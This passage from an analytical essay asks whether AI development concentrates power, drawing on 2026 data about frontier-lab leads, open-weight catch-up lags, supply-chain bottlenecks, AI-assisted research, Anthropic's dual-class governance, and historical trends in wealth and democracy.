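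The group of leading laboratories is also small. According to Artificial Analysis, only one or two laboratories at a time were at the frontier for most of the period since late 2022. The number with a model above 50 points then rose from two to six between early June and mid-July 2026. This count rises whenever all laboratories improve, so it is weak evidence that they are converging. Anthropic's lead over the next company is a better measure, and it shrank from four points to one over the same weeks.

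A major limitation of the index is that it covers only models that companies let outsiders test. A company could widen its lead without the index showing it by keeping its best system for its own researchers.

### How quickly rivals catch up

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in index points, because nobody knows how much power a point is worth. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates this lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each open model that beat all earlier open ones, the lag is how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, with a low of 2.2 months in between.

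These figures cover only levels that open models have already reached. In June 2026 the best open model scored 51 points and the best closed one scored 60. There was no way to know how long open models would take to reach 60.

Other laboratories caught up even faster. Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June with a score of 60, four points ahead of the next-best model. On 16 July, 37 days later, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 57. In early June, only Anthropic had a model that scored that high.

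SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how laboratories catch up with a leader. After one laboratory makes an advance, others work out what it did, copy the method, and often train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. SemiAnalysis finds that the time open models take to catch up halves with each generation. This resembles the earlier toy example in which copying eventually shrank the leader's advantage.

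Copies matter for power only if people use them, and many people do. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and models from American developers for 33 per cent, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

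The chairs call this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But the models also limit what the leading American companies can charge, so a ban would weaken one of the forces that spread power. The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, anyone's lead in adoption lasts much longer than a lead on the index.

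### Bottlenecks in the supply chain

In the table, concentration rises steeply upstream from the models. The figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* as of July 2026, and the index is again the sum of squared shares.

| Layer | Largest share (%) | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19 | 0.11 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63 for the top three firms | 0.14 | 7.1 |
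| High-bandwidth memory | 57 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90 (TSMC) | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing leading-edge chips | 100 (ASML) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99 (China) | 0.98 | 1.0 |

The first row probably makes the market look more fragmented than it is, because it relies on OpenRouter, whose main attraction is that users can switch between models, and leaves out the many people who use one company's chatbot directly. The cloud figure uses revenue as a proxy for computing power, so it excludes companies' use of their own chips, which brings in no cloud revenue. For AI chips, only the leading firm's share is available, at about 86 per cent.

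Most of these figures cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether leaders are extending their lead. The exception is gallium, whose index rose from 0.94 in 2020 to 0.98 in 2025 as the last producers outside China stopped. The leader absorbed what remained of the market, but the figures don't show whether China's size caused the others to stop.

Frontier model releases have become more concentrated by country but not by developer. The index for individual developers has stayed near 0.05, while the index for the countries where they are based rose from 0.30 in 2023 to 0.55 in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models, but in 2025 China released 79 of 164 models and the United States 68, and those two shares alone imply an index of about 0.40. Other countries' share is therefore shrinking while the two leaders remain close. In the game for power, the other players' share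 also shrinks near a two-way tie, but the gap between the leaders grows. The release counts don't show a growing gap yet, and they are a crude measure of power.

Suppliers at a bottleneck have power mainly because they can refuse to sell. If an input makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price makes the chip only 0.9 per cent more expensive, whereas losing the input can stop production. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

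Different actors control the bottlenecks, however. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and China refines the gallium. Power can therefore be spread fairly widely across the whole chain even when every layer has a high concentration index, because several actors can each block the rest. A leader in AI models could not ignore these suppliers until it had replaced them or secured their cooperation.

*Artificial Intelligence* also finds that this concentration results from what countries have built rather than from geology. For rare earths, the index rises from 0.51 for mining to 0.81 for processing, and China's share rises from 69 to 90 per cent. Other countries could also build processing plants, though slowly.

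Electricity is also scarce because grid connections are slow. Connecting a new power plant in the United States now takes about five years, compared with less than two in 2008. The delay slows both leaders and challengers, but it protects companies that have already secured power for their data centres.

### Does AI-led research widen the gaps?

Many forecasts of runaway concentration rely on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and some evidence suggests that AI does a growing share of this research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these estimates.

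A share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. If Claude's 26 per cent took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because its own work takes time and supervision.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

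AI-led research is only one possible cause of this striking change. Progress also sped up in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, around the time laboratories introduced reasoning models and invested more in reinforcement learning. Judging by Anthropic's figure for February 2026, AI led very little research then.

Suppose AI really is responsible for the recent acceleration. Whether the leader pulls away then depends on when its rivals get equally good tools. Take a leader that is three months ahead and builds an AI system that doubles its pace of research:

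- If its rival gets an equally good system at once, both double their pace. The gap in capability stays the same, and the rival now needs only a month and a half to cover it.
- If the rival must first reach the leader's old level by itself, it takes three months. In that time the leader advances as far as it used to in six, so the gap in capability doubles. The rival is still three months behind in time.

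The second case is a form of positive feedback, in which each further doubling would widen the gap again. The first is closer to what happens when companies sell their best models. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model from OpenAI to reach the company's "high" level for the ability to speed up AI development. Subscribers can use it, and developers can buy access for $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). A rival can therefore buy much of the benefit, unless OpenAI blocks the rival's access or keeps something better for itself.

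Faster progress also makes lags harder to interpret. If the whole frontier had sped up sevenfold, a lag of 3.4 months in 2026 would contain as much progress as about 24 months at the old pace, far more than the 9.8-month lag of 2024 contained. Followers would be further behind in capability despite the shorter lag, so a shrinking lag does not by itself show that they are catching up. The sevenfold figure applies to OpenAI's loss and may not carry over to other measures. Loss figures from several laboratories over the same months would be a better test, but METR's calculation covers only one laboratory.

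### Who controls a company

Companies can compete while a handful of people control each of them. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives outside shareholders almost no control, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by a company they own.

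The usual measures of concentration work badly for voting power. If one investor held 50.1 per cent of the votes and thousands of small investors held the rest, the effective number of voters would be about four, even though the largest investor alone would decide any simple majority vote.

Ownership can also spread while control stays concentrated. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing the vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

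The founders' voting share does not grow with the company's success, so this is not positive feedback. The structure does remove one way control might have moved elsewhere, because shareholders who lose confidence in the founders can sell their shares but cannot outvote them. The trust is a separate check, so control is divided between two small groups. The power this gives either group outside the company depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals.

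### Hierarchy, wealth and democracy

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested rival explanations for the rise of large, complex states in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to examine which conditions preceded increases in a society's size, levels of hierarchy and sophistication of government. They tried 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. In the best-supported model, the main drivers were more productive agriculture and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

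This finding fits the idea that competition selects for hierarchy even if nobody intends it, because societies that organise for war absorb or outlast the others. It seems to conflict with the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* that iron spread power by arming ordinary people. Both could be true if rulers came to depend on more of their subjects while the number of independent societies fell. The study measures the scale and structure of societies, not the share of power at the top, and a modern democracy would score high on all of its measures.

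Data on wealth come closer to measuring shares. In *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, Saez and Zucman (2016) find that the richest 0.1 per cent of Americans held 7 per cent of all wealth in 1978 and 22 per cent in 2012, nearly as much as in 1929. This group's wealth therefore grew about 3.4 per cent a year faster than total wealth between 1978 and 2012, after growing more than 2 per cent a year more slowly between 1929 and 1978.

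The size of the recent rise is uncertain. Saez and Zucman infer wealth from the income it produces, which overstates the wealth of people who earn unusually high returns. Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2023) correct for this in *Top Wealth in America* and put the top share at about 15 per cent instead of more than 20. People also move in and out of the top group, so a rising share does not mean that the same families are increasing their share.

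For companies, the trend in concentration depends on how one defines the market. *Artificial Intelligence* reviews research showing that more than three quarters of US industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s. Yet between 1990 and 2014, concentration fell within local markets while it rose nationally, which can happen when a national chain enters a town and competes with its only shop. In narrowly defined product markets, the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019.

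Political power has also become both more and less concentrated over time. Huntington (1991), in *Democracy's Third Wave*, counts 29 democracies by 1926, 12 in 1942, 36 in 1962 and 30 in 1975, before another large expansion. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2025*, which uses different definitions, counts 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies were in the majority.

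These reversals are evidence that concentrated political power has been reversible so far. But the recovery after 1942 began with the Allied victory in the Second World War, when outside armies overthrew several dictatorships, and a single world power would face no outside armies.

### Projecting from economies that needed workers

All of these societies needed human labour, so the historical record cannot show directly what happens when that need disappears. It does show that the need for labour did not guarantee people a share of power. Germany depended on millions of industrial workers when its democracy collapsed in 1933, and ancient empires depended on farmers who had almost no say in how they were ruled. Predictions that AI will end a long period of such guarantees therefore rest on too favourable a view of the past.

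The wealth data are the hardest to project. The gap between the annual growth rates of top fortunes and total wealth changed by more than 5 percentage points between the two periods, so taxes, wars and regulation can have large effects. But in both periods most people earned wages, which allowed them to save, pay taxes and strike. In the earlier ten-actor model's terms, the data reflect the difference between feedback and redistribution in an economy with wages, and full automation could change both feedback and redistribution.

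The link between military technology and larger states may also weaken. Iron weapons and cavalry favoured societies that could feed and equip many fighters. If machines did the fighting, a small population with a large industrial base could have the same advantage. Competition might still favour whoever organises best for war, but the winner would have less reason to govern many people.

Even the 2026 figures come from an industry that still relies on human researchers, who take their knowledge with them when they change employers and so help rivals catch up. If AI systems did nearly all the research, less knowledge would spread this way, and the rapid changes of leader seen in 2026 could become rarer. Rivals could still train their models on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation, but only while the leader lets others use its best models.
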